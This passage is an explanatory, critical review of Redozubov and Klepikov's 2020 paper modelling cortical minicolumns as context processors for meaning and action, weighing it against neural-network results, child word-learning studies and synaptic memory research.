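# Redozubov and Klepikov's 2020 paper on the meaning of things in a strong AI architecture

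## The paper and the problem it sets out to solve

*The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture* is an eleven-page paper by Alexey Redozubov and Dmitry Klepikov, published in 2020 in the proceedings of AGI-20, the thirteenth international conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use "strong AI" to mean AGI, a machine with the general thinking ability of a person. They think the best way to build one is to copy the principle on which the human brain works, and they propose a model of that principle. In the model, small groups of neurons in the cerebral cortex, called minicolumns, each interpret the same input by a different rule and compare the result with memory. An interpretation close to something already in memory is the meaning of the input.

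The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own. For support, it cites published neuroscience and, at one point, refers to computer programs on a website.

Redozubov and Klepikov both give their affiliation as TrueBrainComputing, in Moscow. Underline, the platform that hosts recordings of the AGI-20 conference, describes Redozubov on its profile page *Alexey Redozubov* as a "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer". Springer published the paper on pages 290–300 of *Artificial General Intelligence*, volume 12177 of its Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence. In the volume's preface, Goertzel, Panov and colleagues (2020) report that the programme committee accepted 22 long papers for talks and 17 for posters from 60 submissions. The conference met online in June 2020, and AGI-20's *Schedule* (2020) lists the paper in the poster session of Thursday 25 June.

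### Neural networks, features and convolution

Redozubov and Klepikov set their model against artificial neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of a picture, into an output, such as the name of a letter, by means of many small and similar calculations. Each unit of the network takes some numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

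*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ − *θ*)

In the version that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, *f* makes the unit output 1 if the weighted sum exceeds the threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise. Redozubov and Klepikov call this unit a "threshold adder". Modern networks use smoother functions and stack the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. To train a network, one runs it on an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with a great many examples.

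A feature is a property of the input that helps to tell one thing from another, such as a closed loop in a letter or the pitch of a sound. In older systems, an engineer chose the features by hand and gave the program a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature. A network with several layers learns its features in training. The early layers come to respond to whatever properties of the input help the later layers reduce the error.

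A convolutional network is a neural network, used mostly for images, that slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the whole picture. A three-by-three kernel has nine weights and fits in 676 places on a picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high. At each place, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the kernel by the nine weights and adds up the products. The result is a map of where the kernel's pattern occurs in the picture. A layer that connected every pixel to each of those 676 outputs by a separate weight would need 529,984 weights, and it would have to learn the same pen stroke separately in each part of the picture.

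Redozubov and Klepikov describe the kernel as a kind of memory that stores letters, numbers and images. This description is loose, because kernels in the first layer of a trained network usually respond to edges and patches of contrast, and only later layers combine these into anything like a letter. But Redozubov and Klepikov ask a good question about what justifies applying the same kernel everywhere, and their answer is the geometry of the world. A letter remains the same letter when it moves across the page, and the engineer who designs a convolutional network builds that fact in. They want a system that finds such rules for itself by observing how its inputs change, in sound or any other information as well as in pictures.

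### The argument against defining things by their signs

Redozubov and Klepikov begin their case for needing such a system with an old problem in philosophy. They say that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle asked what a thing is. A thing has outward signs, which seem to define it, but it also seems to have an essence, which is more specific than the signs and which nobody manages to put into words. Redozubov and Klepikov reason that if people could state the essence in the same terms as the signs, there would be no puzzle, because a list of signs would be the definition. They cite no text by any of the three philosophers, and the rest of their argument relies little on this history. It depends mainly on the claim that a list of signs never amounts to a definition.

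A list of signs might work for two or three kinds of thing, but a person deals with tens of thousands, and each appears in an enormous variety of forms. The number of possible cases grows so fast that nobody can list or learn them all, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Thirty yes-or-no signs allow about a billion combinations, and three hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

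Redozubov and Klepikov infer that a neural network that tries to remember all the signs must run into this explosion. They add that a lifetime would be too short to train a human brain the way a neural network is trained. Yet people don't need to be shown things for very long before they recognise them. The brain must therefore avoid the explosion somehow, and the rest of the paper proposes how.

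The most concrete version of the argument comes later in the paper and uses the letters "O" and "Q". Suppose a program describes each letter by a vector of features. Someone has to decide how long the vector should be, then keep the main features and drop the rest so that the calculation stays manageable. The tail of the "Q" looks like a minor feature because it is small, but a program that drops it can no longer tell the two letters apart. Redozubov and Klepikov conclude that in ordinary life no feature is safe to discard, because nobody knows beforehand which one will be decisive.

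This is a fair objection to one particular procedure, in which an engineer first compresses a set of pictures, keeping only the ways in which they vary most, and then trains a classifier on the result. The compression can remove the tail before the classifier receives anything. A network that learns its own features from labelled letters does not have this problem, at least not in this form. When such a network outputs "O" for a "Q", training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the tail is the part of the picture that can reduce it. The tail therefore becomes a strong feature, however few pixels it covers. Engineers already built most image recognisers this way in 2020, so the example did not fit the systems that the paper set out to criticise. A narrower worry remains, because training gives no special weight to a detail that never affected the error, and such a detail may matter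 later.

The example of combinatorial explosion is stronger than the inference from it that neural networks fail. A network fits a function with a fixed number of weights instead of storing a list of combinations, and that function returns an output even for combinations that never occurred in training. The output is often right because new things tend to share parts and regularities with old ones. Experiments are needed to find out how well this works, since counting the possible cases cannot show it.

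The remedy that Redozubov and Klepikov suggest for the explosion does not follow either. They trace much of the trouble to continuous quantities, which can take infinitely many values, and expect a discrete description to help by making the number of cases finite. But three hundred yes-or-no signs are discrete, and their combinations, though finite, are still far too many to list.

### How neural networks have fared since 2020

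Large language models are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word, and many now also accept pictures. They generalise far better than Redozubov and Klepikov's argument suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Because the mathematical result was new, it could not have been in a memorised list of old cases.

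They are interested instead in tasks that people find easy, and the exam in the title consists of 544 of them. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The tasks come in families of four close variants, so the exam is a useful check on Redozubov and Klepikov's worry about things that appear in many forms.

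Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered correctly 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and could solve every family given several attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent, with individual models between 80.5 and 92.4. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably was much larger for weaker models, reaching 80 percentage points.

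These figures probably make the models look worse than they are on easy tasks in general. A family's original task entered the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so Kelly and colleagues were deliberately collecting weak spots. Even with that bias, the results do not look like an explosion. The best models can do all of these tasks, in all their variants, but not consistently.

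The models' errors are still relevant to the "O" and "Q" example. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps much less with perception than with text. The neon sign is the kind of task Redozubov and Klepikov had in mind, since the answer depends on a detail that fills a small part of the picture. The scores alone cannot show whether a model failed to take in the detail or registered it and then made a mistake.

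The complaint about the amount of teaching has held up much better. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words. At a million words a month, a child would need about 83,000 years to hear one trillion, so Redozubov and Klepikov's remark that a lifetime would be too short is literally true for language and present methods.

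Frank also found a difference in how the learning proceeds. The analysis used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. It treats a child's ability *θ* at age *t* as

*θ*(*t*) = *ξ* + *κ* log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

where *ξ* is the child's basic efficiency as a learner, *a*₀ a reference age and *H* a constant for waking hours. The number that matters is *κ*. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to *t* raised to the power *κ*. If *κ* is 1, every word heard counts as much as the one before, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. For the five groups of children Frank estimated *κ* at between 10.6 and 13.3, which means that doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat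 "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. On a comparable measure, their *κ* stayed around 1. The values for children come from a statistical fit to parents' reports, which also reflect children's general progress in talking, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain. The difference between 1 and 10 is large enough that a gap would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

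Large models can also learn a new word or task from a few examples, but Frank argues that this ability typically emerges only after training on vastly more data than any child receives.

Limiting language models to the number of words a child hears has not so far made them learn like children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reviewed models from related work and from the BabyLM challenge, a competition that caps training text at 10 or 100 million words. These models generally do worse than people on grammar tests, even though many of them go through the same text several times, up to ten times in one case, while a child hears it once.

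Meaning appears to be harder to learn than grammar. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of what children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said at home, about 2.8 million words and word fragments. The larger of their two GPT-2 models picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It scored 50.1 per cent on a test of basic world knowledge. These are harsh conditions, because the transcripts contain far less language than a child hears in early life. Models trained on larger sets of artificial dialogues improved more on questions of meaning as their data grew.

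Redozubov and Klepikov were right that people learn from far less than neural networks do, but wrong that networks cannot cope with the variety of things. The fact that people learn from less does not yet support their model. A child has sights, gestures and a parent's attention to go with the words, as Bazin and colleagues point out, and a text-only model has none of these. Feng and colleagues think the gap probably has many causes, including the networks' design, training and data. Frank suggests that children may learn quickly because their memory and processing speed grow in early childhood and because they use words they already know to work out new ones. Any of these could explain quick learning even if the cortex does not work as Redozubov and Klepikov suppose, and their paper gives no figure for how many examples their model would need.

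## How a context turns an input into a meaning and a choice of action

Redozubov and Klepikov start from the claim that an input has no meaning of its own. A sentence, a sound or a picture acquires one only when somebody restates it in other terms, and there are many sets of terms to choose from. A context is a rule for restating. They write *I* for the input, *Context*ₙ for rule number *n*, and *I*′ₙ for the interpretation that the rule produces:

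*I*′ₙ = *Context*ₙ(*I*)

A context processor applies one such rule to the input and compares the resulting interpretation with *Memory*. If the interpretation resembles something there, the rule probably suits the input, and the interpretation is a meaning of that input. All the context processors of a cortical zone do this at the same time, each with its own rule. Redozubov and Klepikov suggest that there may be a million of them, and call the whole set the space of contexts.

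When several contexts produce a match, the input has several meanings. If the system needs only one, it picks at random, with closer matches more likely to be chosen. The simplest way is to make each context's probability proportional to its closeness *ρ*, so that a context with a closeness of 0.9 is chosen over one with 0.6 three times out of five. Redozubov and Klepikov do not explain how to measure closeness or how close an interpretation must be to count as a match.

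*An Artificial Neural Network Architecture Based on Context Transformations in Cortical Minicolumns* (Morzhakov and Redozubov, 2017) describes a small program built on an earlier version of the model. In their account, a zone passes on both the thing it has recognised and the context in which it recognised it, much as someone who reads a tilted sign ends up with both the words and the tilt. Neighbouring minicolumns apply similar rules, so a good match tends to raise activity in a whole patch of them, and the zone passes on only the peaks.

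The comparison requires what Redozubov and Klepikov call active memory, which takes a pattern and responds if it holds a match. Ordinary computer memory instead takes an address and returns whatever is stored there. In the model, every context processor has its own copy of the memory, so it can check its result without waiting for the others.

Redozubov and Klepikov compare this with Alan Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. In their account, each device that tried a setting needed its own way of detecting the expected words. This is historically loose, because Turing's machines tested for contradictions between a setting and a guessed piece of the message, rather than deciphering the text and checking it for words. But the comparison illustrates the principle of trying many keys at once and recognising the right one by its result.

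### A worked example with a simple cipher

A much simpler cipher, which does not appear in the paper, illustrates the steps. The sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. The contexts are the 26 possible shifts, including a shift of zero. The memory is a list of English words.

If the input is "KHOOR", moving each letter back one place gives "JGNNQ", and moving each back two places gives "IFMMP". Neither is on the list. Moving each back three places gives "HELLO", which is on the list, and no other shift produces a word. The meaning is therefore "HELLO", and the context is "three places back".

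"JOLLY" is harder to interpret because it is a word as it stands but also becomes "CHEER" when shifted back seven places. Both matches are exact, so the random choice gives each an equal chance. More input would settle the matter, since "JOLLY BW" is nonsense as it stands but the same shift turns it into "CHEER UP". A person who saw "JOLLY" alone would have a good reason to prefer the plain reading, because most of the text that people read is not in cipher. The algorithm doesn't use this kind of knowledge because it weights contexts by how closely they match, not by how common they are.

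How often will a match occur by accident? For a random string, the expected number of chance matches is

26 × (words of that length in memory) / 26^(length)

With 1,000 three-letter words in memory, this comes to about 1.5, so a meaningless three-letter string will usually seem to mean something. With 5,000 five-letter words, it is about 0.01. Real words share common letters and letter patterns, which makes coincidences such as "JOLLY" and "CHEER" somewhat more frequent than the formula gives. A match is still good evidence, provided the input is long enough.

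The number of chance matches depends heavily on the measure of closeness. Each five-letter word has 125 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one letter. If the context processors accept those as well, the expected number of chance matches for a random five-letter string rises from 0.01 to about 1.4. A system that tolerates misprints therefore needs longer inputs or other evidence for its interpretation to be equally reliable.

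The example also raises a doubt about the word "meaning". The procedure finds the right reading of the input, but someone who spoke no English could use the word list to turn "KHOOR" into "HELLO" without learning that it is a greeting. Redozubov and Klepikov would presumably answer that the brain's memory holds descriptions of the world and not bare words, but that leaves the question of how those descriptions came to have a meaning.

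### Learning the rules from eye movements

Unlike a codebreaker who knows the 26 rules in advance, a brain has to learn its rules from experience. Redozubov and Klepikov propose that it learns the rules for vision through microsaccades, the tiny, rapid movements that the eyes make even when a person looks steadily at one spot. The scene hardly changes during such a quick movement, so the brain receives practically the same image twice, in two positions. It also receives a signal for the movement itself from the superior colliculi, a pair of midbrain structures that help direct the eyes. That signal labels the change from the first image to the second.

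Suppose a row of five light sensors reads 0 1 1 0 0 before a certain movement and 0 0 1 1 0 after it. The rule could be that every value moves one place to the right, or that the second and fourth sensors swap values. If the same movement later turns 1 0 0 0 0 into 0 1 0 0 0, only the first rule fits both cases. With enough before-and-after readings for each movement, the brain could work out each movement's rule, so nobody would have to build in the geometry as the designer of a convolutional network does.

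Morzhakov and Redozubov tested part of this idea. They trained a separate small neural network for each rule, using pairs of compressed descriptions of handwritten digits before and after a shift, a rotation or a change of size. The trained networks could also transform a triangle, although the training pictures contained no triangles. This is some evidence that a rule learned from one set of shapes works on another, though a triangle drawn in pen strokes is fairly similar to a digit. Morzhakov and Redozubov also chose the rules and made the pairs themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the eye-movement signal can be used to learn which changes belong together, as it is supposed to be.

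Vision is a favourable case because the body supplies a precise label for each change. Redozubov and Klepikov believe that the same logic works for sound and any other information, as long as one can observe how the information changes when some phenomenon is present. It is hard to see what would replace the eye-movement signal for a phenomenon such as sarcasm. A learner would need many remarks in both sincere and sarcastic versions, plus some independent sign of which was which.

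A later article on the same approach, *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1*, widens the idea of a context further by proposing that one can form around any concept. The context is a point of view from which the description of the world changes according to known rules. If this point of view yields an adequate interpretation, the thing behind the concept is present. This would remove the need for lists of features, but every concept would need a set of rules, which makes it more important to explain how a brain learns them.

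### Recognising a thing in a context where it never appeared

The main benefit Redozubov and Klepikov claim for the design is generalisation. A person who has met a thing in one context should recognise it in all others, even those where they have never seen it. Each context transforms the input differently, but every context processor compares its result with the same memory.

In the cipher, once "ROBOT" is in the word list, the system can recognise it in all 26 forms, including "URERW", without further examples. A learner that stored every form separately would need 260,000 entries for 10,000 words, whereas the context model needs 10,000 words and 26 rules. If people's knowledge has this structure, that would help explain why they learn from so few examples.

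The saving depends on the rules being the same for everything and on the input containing all the information a rule needs. Both conditions hold for a shift of the alphabet and nearly hold for a small shift of an image, but they fail for many other changes. When a person seen from the front turns their head, an ear comes into view that was not in the first picture, and no rule can compute its shape from that picture alone. An observer can guess the shape only by using knowledge of heads, which would not help with a turning teapot. The rule for "seen from the side" therefore depends on the thing being seen, so rules and memories can no longer be neatly separated.

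Generalisation can also go too far. A "6" turned upside down matches a "9", so a system that assumes rotation never changes what a symbol is will confuse them. It can avoid this mistake only if it keeps the context along with the match, as in Morzhakov and Redozubov's account, and uses that context to decide which digit is on the page.

### Choosing an action

Redozubov and Klepikov use almost the same scheme to explain behaviour. They reject the idea that the brain first identifies the situation and then looks up what to do in it, because there are too many situations and actions for anyone to learn all the pairings. Instead, each context now stands for a possible action. The context processor receives the current situation *S* and applies *Model*ₙ, a rule that predicts how action *n* would change it:

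*S*′ₙ = *Model*ₙ(*S*)

A part of the model called the critic then compares the predicted situation *S*′ₙ with memory and gives it a value *V*ₙ. The system carries out the action with the highest value.

Suppose that someone is standing at a bus stop in the rain, a kilometre from home. Three context processors might produce these predictions, with values invented for the example:

| Action | Predicted situation | Value |
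|---|---|---|
| Wait for the bus | Home in 20 minutes, slightly damp | 6 |
| Walk | Home in 12 minutes, soaked | 3 |
| Call a taxi | Home in 10 minutes, dry, with less money | 5 |

The person waits for the bus because that option has the highest value. A system that always chose the highest value would never find out whether its predictions about taxis were wrong, so Redozubov and Klepikov allow a random choice when the aim is to explore. If each option's probability is proportional to its value, the person waits 43 per cent of the time, takes a taxi 36 per cent and walks 21 per cent. They also cite research that they take to confirm a role for quantum mechanics in human decisions, but this step requires only an ordinary random draw.

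Redozubov and Klepikov think thought works in the same way, except that the action changes a person's internal picture of the world instead of moving muscles. They also stress how similar choosing an action is to finding a meaning. The two processes have the same structure, but their scores measure different things. A meaning is chosen because it closely matches something in memory, but a predicted car crash may closely match a remembered one, and that is a reason to avoid it. The critic therefore needs a memory of how good or bad past situations were, as well as of what they were like.

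Redozubov and Klepikov say that the ability to evaluate comes from experience, but they don't explain how experience sets the values or what makes a situation good in the first place. This is a serious gap because the model looks only one step ahead. Suppose a woman has locked herself out and her neighbour has a spare key. Her best first step is to leave her own door and go to the neighbour's, where she will still be outside and without a key. She will do this only if the critic already assigns a high value to standing at the neighbour's door.

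A standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, is to include in a situation's value the rewards that are likely to follow from it. A program can learn such values by repeatedly correcting its estimates. Redozubov and Klepikov point to adaptive critics, a method of this kind, for handling large numbers of situations and actions. If the critic estimates values well, predicting one step ahead can be enough to choose an action. But most of the difficulty of planning then lies in training the critic, and their model leaves open how to do that.

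The alternative is to predict several steps ahead, but the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. If there are ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. Even a single step can have many options. A human arm can move in seven independent ways, and if each has only ten settings, the arm has ten million possible positions.

### Whether the explosion moves from features to contexts

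The same multiplication is a problem for the account of meaning. Redozubov and Klepikov introduced contexts to avoid a combinatorial explosion, and the system indeed no longer needs a separate memory of every thing in every context. But the number of contexts still multiplies with each independent kind of context. Morzhakov and Redozubov's program needed 405 contexts for single digits, because it combined nine shifts, nine sizes and five rotations. Six independent kinds of context with ten values each would use up the million context processors that Redozubov and Klepikov suggest for a zone. A remark in conversation can easily vary in six ways, such as speaker, listener, subject, tone, preceding event and purpose.

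More contexts also produce more false meanings. With the cipher's 26 contexts, a random five-letter string had a 1 per cent chance of matching a word. With a million unrelated rules in place of the 26 shifts, the same string would have about 420 chance matches, and Redozubov and Klepikov's system would have difficulty finding the right meaning among them. Longer inputs would solve this problem, but they would not reduce the number of contexts to check.

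Redozubov and Klepikov's defence against the explosion is to use discrete descriptions at every stage of processing. This helps within each kind of context, since the system can check five angles instead of every possible one. But it doesn't limit the number of kinds of context, just as it didn't limit the number of signs. It is also in tension with the example of "O" and "Q", from which Redozubov and Klepikov concluded that no detail is safe to discard. Making a description discrete means discarding the differences between nearby cases, and sometimes one of those differences will matter.

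A better reply involves layers. Morzhakov and Redozubov suggest that the patterns one zone detects may serve as contexts for another. They connect this with the two-stream hypothesis, a widely accepted account of perception in which one brain pathway deals mainly with where things are and another with what they are. The contexts in the "where" pathway are positions and angles, while a context in the "what" pathway might be a particular digit, and the interpretation would then describe what is left over, such as handwriting style.

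If separate zones could deal with shift, size and rotation one after another, the digit program would need 9 + 9 + 5 = 23 contexts instead of 405. But an early zone has to choose before the later ones have run. Suppose the sender of the cipher also writes some words backwards, so that "HELLO" becomes "ROOHK". The first zone tries the 26 shifts, and the correct one gives "OLLEH", which is not on the word list, so the zone has no match to guide its choice. If it passes on all 26 results, the second zone has to check each of them forwards and backwards, which is the same 52 combinations a single zone would have to check.

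The first zone could succeed if its memory instead held how common each letter is in English. Some letters are much more common than others, and writing a word backwards does not change which letters it contains. In a long message, the shift that produces a normal mixture of letters is almost certainly the right one, whatever the direction of the words. Layers can therefore prevent the explosion when each stage can check some regularity that does not depend on the later stages. Neither paper investigates whether sights, sounds and conversations usually provide such regularities.

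Enigma illustrates the same point on a larger scale. The German army's version had about a million possible arrangements of its rotors, the turning wheels that scrambled the letters, and machines could try them all. But it also had a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, with about 150 trillion possible settings for each rotor arrangement. Machines working in parallel could never have tried every combination. Turing's machines succeeded because they used a guessed piece of the message to rule out enormous numbers of plugboard settings at once by logic. Redozubov and Klepikov's comparison includes trying many keys but leaves out this elimination step, and a brain that had to deal with many kinds of context at once would probably need something similar.

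### Inputs that match nothing in memory

Under Redozubov and Klepikov's definition, an input that matches nothing in any context has no meaning. That is reasonable for random noise, but every word and animal was once new to each person. The system must be able to store such inputs, and it is unclear which context's version it should store when none of them matched.

The system can store an unfamiliar input as it arrived. Suppose "ROBOT" is not in the cipher system's memory and first arrives as "URERW". If the system stores "URERW", it will later recognise "ROBOT" as the same word shifted by three places. But it will label the plain word as enciphered, because it treats the first form it received as the standard one. The system could instead store the results of all 26 shifts, but then every later appearance of the word would match in all 26 contexts, and the system could no longer tell which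 shift the sender used.

Morzhakov and Redozubov noticed this problem and remarked that a system that remembers samples must choose the context in which to remember them. Their program avoids this choice because they trained its detectors on labelled digits with the usual method for neural networks.

In Redozubov and Klepikov's model, when a new memory forms, the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, generates a key for it that encodes information about time and place. *Interesting A(G)I attempt*, a post on the online forum of the AI company Numenta, quotes a project's description of a very similar idea, in which a memory needs one pattern for the information and another to identify it. Such a key could help a person find the memory again, but it does not determine which interpretation goes into the memory.

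Most new inputs are less strange than an unknown word, because they combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. People can understand a newspaper even though they have seen few of its sentences before. A picture of a cup on the left and a dog on the right may need one shift for the cup and another for the dog. A zone could output both results if it passed on several peaks of activity, as Morzhakov and Redozubov propose. To understand that the dog is about to knock over the cup, the system would also have to combine the two results into a description of the scene, and Redozubov and Klepikov give no rule for that.

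## The claims about minicolumns and memory in the brain

Redozubov and Klepikov's algorithm can describe the human cortex correctly only if each minicolumn can compute on its own and store its zone's entire memory.

### The minicolumn as a computer

In many parts of the cortex, the cell bodies line up in vertical cords about 50 micrometres wide, called minicolumns. Redozubov and Klepikov add that the hundred or so neurons in each minicolumn connect densely up and down it and far less to the minicolumns beside it. They credit Vernon Mountcastle, the neurophysiologist who discovered cortical columns in the 1950s, with the hypothesis that the column is the brain's main unit of processing. Many neuroscientists take that hypothesis seriously. But Redozubov and Klepikov go much further and call every minicolumn an independent computer, citing only a web page of Redozubov's own programs.

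They also say that experiments have repeatedly shown minicolumns to be the main functional element of the cortex, citing a 2003 article by Keiji Tanaka about a region that helps recognise objects. The article's title describes clusters of cells with "similar but slightly different stimulus selectivities". Such clusters are compatible with almost any theory of columns, and are not evidence that a column transforms its input by a rule and checks the result against a memory.

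Some neuroscientists doubt that cortical columns have any function. Horton and Adams (2005) subtitled their review *The cortical column* "a structure without a function". Their main example was the ocular dominance column, a group of cells in the visual cortex that respond more strongly to one eye than to the other. Some species have these columns and others don't, they vary widely even within a species, and nobody has found an ability that depends on them. The example shows that a regular structure in the cortex need not be a unit of computation, but it does not refute Redozubov and Klepikov, because ocular dominance columns are much wider than minicolumns.

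What a cortical column does is still an open question. In 2024, Mikhailov and Karavay wrote in *On Function of the Cortical Column and Its Significance for Machine Learning* that there was no consensus, and offered their own proposal. In 2025, Favorov and Kursun accepted Mountcastle's idea of one operation repeated across the cortex, but wrote in *Feedforward extraction of behaviorally significant information by neocortical columns* that the operation's nature was poorly understood.

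Favorov and Kursun also give a reason to doubt that a single minicolumn could do the job. Layer 4, which receives most of the input to a cortical area, has only 30 to 60 excitatory neurons per minicolumn. In their computer model, these cells must respond to the input in enough different ways for the next layer to extract useful features by simple addition, and 30 to 60 cells are too few. Seven neighbouring minicolumns together have 200 to 400, which is enough. The anatomy also supports this, because incoming fibres and the branches of layer 4 cells spread well beyond 50 micrometres, so neighbouring minicolumns share much of their input.

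Favorov and Kursun's account is also a model, and it needs 200 cells partly because of the task they gave it. The shared wiring is harder to reconcile with the claim that minicolumns are independent computers. Redozubov and Klepikov could make each group of seven minicolumns a context processor without changing the algorithm, but a zone with a million minicolumns would then have only about 143,000 contexts.

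### Memory in clusters of receptors

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories by changing synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, but a few disagree. In an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 126 Randy Gallistel* (2022), the psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that the brain could store something like a number more reliably by writing it in a code inside a single neuron. Redozubov and Klepikov favour a third view, that the elements of memory are clusters of receptors, the molecules on a neuron's surface that respond to chemical signals.

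Redozubov and Klepikov take this idea from A. N. Radchenko, a researcher in St Petersburg. They date both of the works they cite to 2014, but the works are older. Radchenko set out the theory in *Information Mechanisms of Neuron and Neural memory* (2002) and developed it in *The information key to brain memory problem* (2006).

In this theory, receptors drift out of the synapses and form clusters on the membrane between them. Chemical signals leak to each cluster from ten or twenty nearby synapses and arrive after different delays. Only certain patterns of nerve impulses make enough of these signals arrive at the same moment to affect the cluster, and those patterns serve as its address.

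Each cluster works as a switch. Its receptors carry two layers of electric charge, one on each side of the membrane, which attract each other and can be close together or far apart. Radchenko relates the gap *λ* between them to the membrane voltage *U* by

*B*²*U*² = *λ*² ln[(1 − *k*)/(*λ* − *k*)]

where *k* is the smallest possible gap and *B* is a constant. If *k* is below about 0.31, there is a range of voltages at which the gap can be either wide or narrow, and the cluster stays in whichever state it was in. If *k* is higher, each voltage allows only one gap and the switch no longer works.

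To store a 1, the right pattern of impulses must reach the cluster while another signal raises the neuron's voltage. The receptors then stay apart long enough to stick to their neighbours, which raises *k* and disables the switch. A switch that still works stands for a 0. When the same pattern returns, a working switch flips and triggers an impulse, but a disabled one does not. The memory is therefore read out with its 0s and 1s reversed, and Radchenko suggests that inhibitory synapses could reverse them again.

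Radchenko derives this from a balance of electrical, chemical and elastic forces and from published findings about receptors, and concludes that the hypothesis of changing synapses is unnecessary. The derivation shows at most that such a switch is possible. Evidence that the brain uses it would have to come from an experiment in which changing the clusters changes what an animal remembers. Neither Radchenko nor Redozubov and Klepikov describe such an experiment.

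There is evidence of that kind for synapses. Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, taught rats to fear the stimulation of a nerve pathway. When they weakened the pathway's synapses, the rats stopped showing the fear, and when they strengthened the synapses again, the fear returned. Uytiepo and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used electron microscopes to examine neurons that had been active while mice learned. These neurons had reorganised and enlarged some of their synapses but, contrary to a simple version of the theory, did not preferentially connect to one another. Neither study rules out a further store elsewhere in the cell, but they make it hard to agree with Radchenko that memory needs no change in synapses.

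### Whether a minicolumn can hold a gigabyte

Redozubov and Klepikov say their model made it possible to show that the hundred neurons of a minicolumn can store about a gigabyte. They give neither the calculation nor a source. They add that 3,000 books would be enough for a very detailed diary of a whole life, and that each minicolumn could therefore hold all of a person's memories.

The comparison with books is reasonable. A gigabyte divided among 3,000 books gives each about 330,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Over 70 years, the diary could run to about 6,500 words a day. It would leave out much that people recognise but could not easily describe, such as a face or a voice. Still, Redozubov and Klepikov are right that a description takes far less space than a recording.

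Fitting the diary into a hundred neurons is harder. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, or 80 million per neuron. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each must store 8,000 bits. In his 2017 talk *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Numenta co-founder Jeff Hawkins puts the number of excitatory synapses on a typical cortical neuron at between 5,000 and 30,000. Even with 30,000, each synapse would have to store about 2,700 bits.

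Measurements suggest that a synapse stores fewer than five bits. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared pairs of synapses that connect the same two neurons in a rat's hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so the difference between their sizes indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. They concluded that the brain could distinguish about 26 strengths, or 4.7 bits. In 2024, Samavat and colleagues analysed such synapses by another method and estimated 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

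Redozubov and Klepikov could reply that their model does not store memory in the strengths of synapses. But Radchenko's figures for receptor clusters are also far too low. The 2006 article gives 10,000 to a million clusters per neuron, each storing a 0 or a 1, and the 2002 article gives one to ten million for a whole column.

Mikhailov and Karavay estimate that a region with 1,000 minicolumns could learn about a million patterns, each consisting of 100 active minicolumns. If the patterns were random, specifying each one would take about 464 bits, or 58 megabytes for the whole region.

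| Basis of the estimate | Capacity of one minicolumn |
|---|---|
| Redozubov and Klepikov | 1 gigabyte |
| Receptor clusters, Radchenko, 2006 | 0.125 to 12.5 megabytes |
| Receptor clusters, Radchenko, 2002 | 0.125 to 1.25 megabytes |
| Synapses with 4.7 bits each | 0.6 megabytes |
| Learned patterns, Mikhailov and Karavay | 0.06 megabytes |

The most generous of these alternatives is 80 times too small. Redozubov and Klepikov propose that a cluster acts as a chemical key, which would let it store more than one bit, because the combination of chemicals it responds to is itself information. With a million clusters per neuron, each key would need 80 bits, so it would have to pick out one combination from about 10²⁴. Radchenko works with only two kinds of chemical, one excitatory and one inhibitory. The brain has many more, but Redozubov and Klepikov cite no evidence that clusters can distinguish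 combinations with anything like this precision.

### A full copy in every minicolumn

Redozubov and Klepikov claim that each zone of the cortex stores its own type of information, and that every minicolumn in the zone holds all of it. They compare this to a blockchain, where every computer in a network keeps a complete copy of the same record. Their main evidence is that nobody has found the place where memories are stored. The psychologist Karl Lashley looked for it in the first half of the twentieth century by removing different parts of rats' brains, but did not find it. Redozubov and Klepikov also say that people who have had large strokes usually keep their memories.

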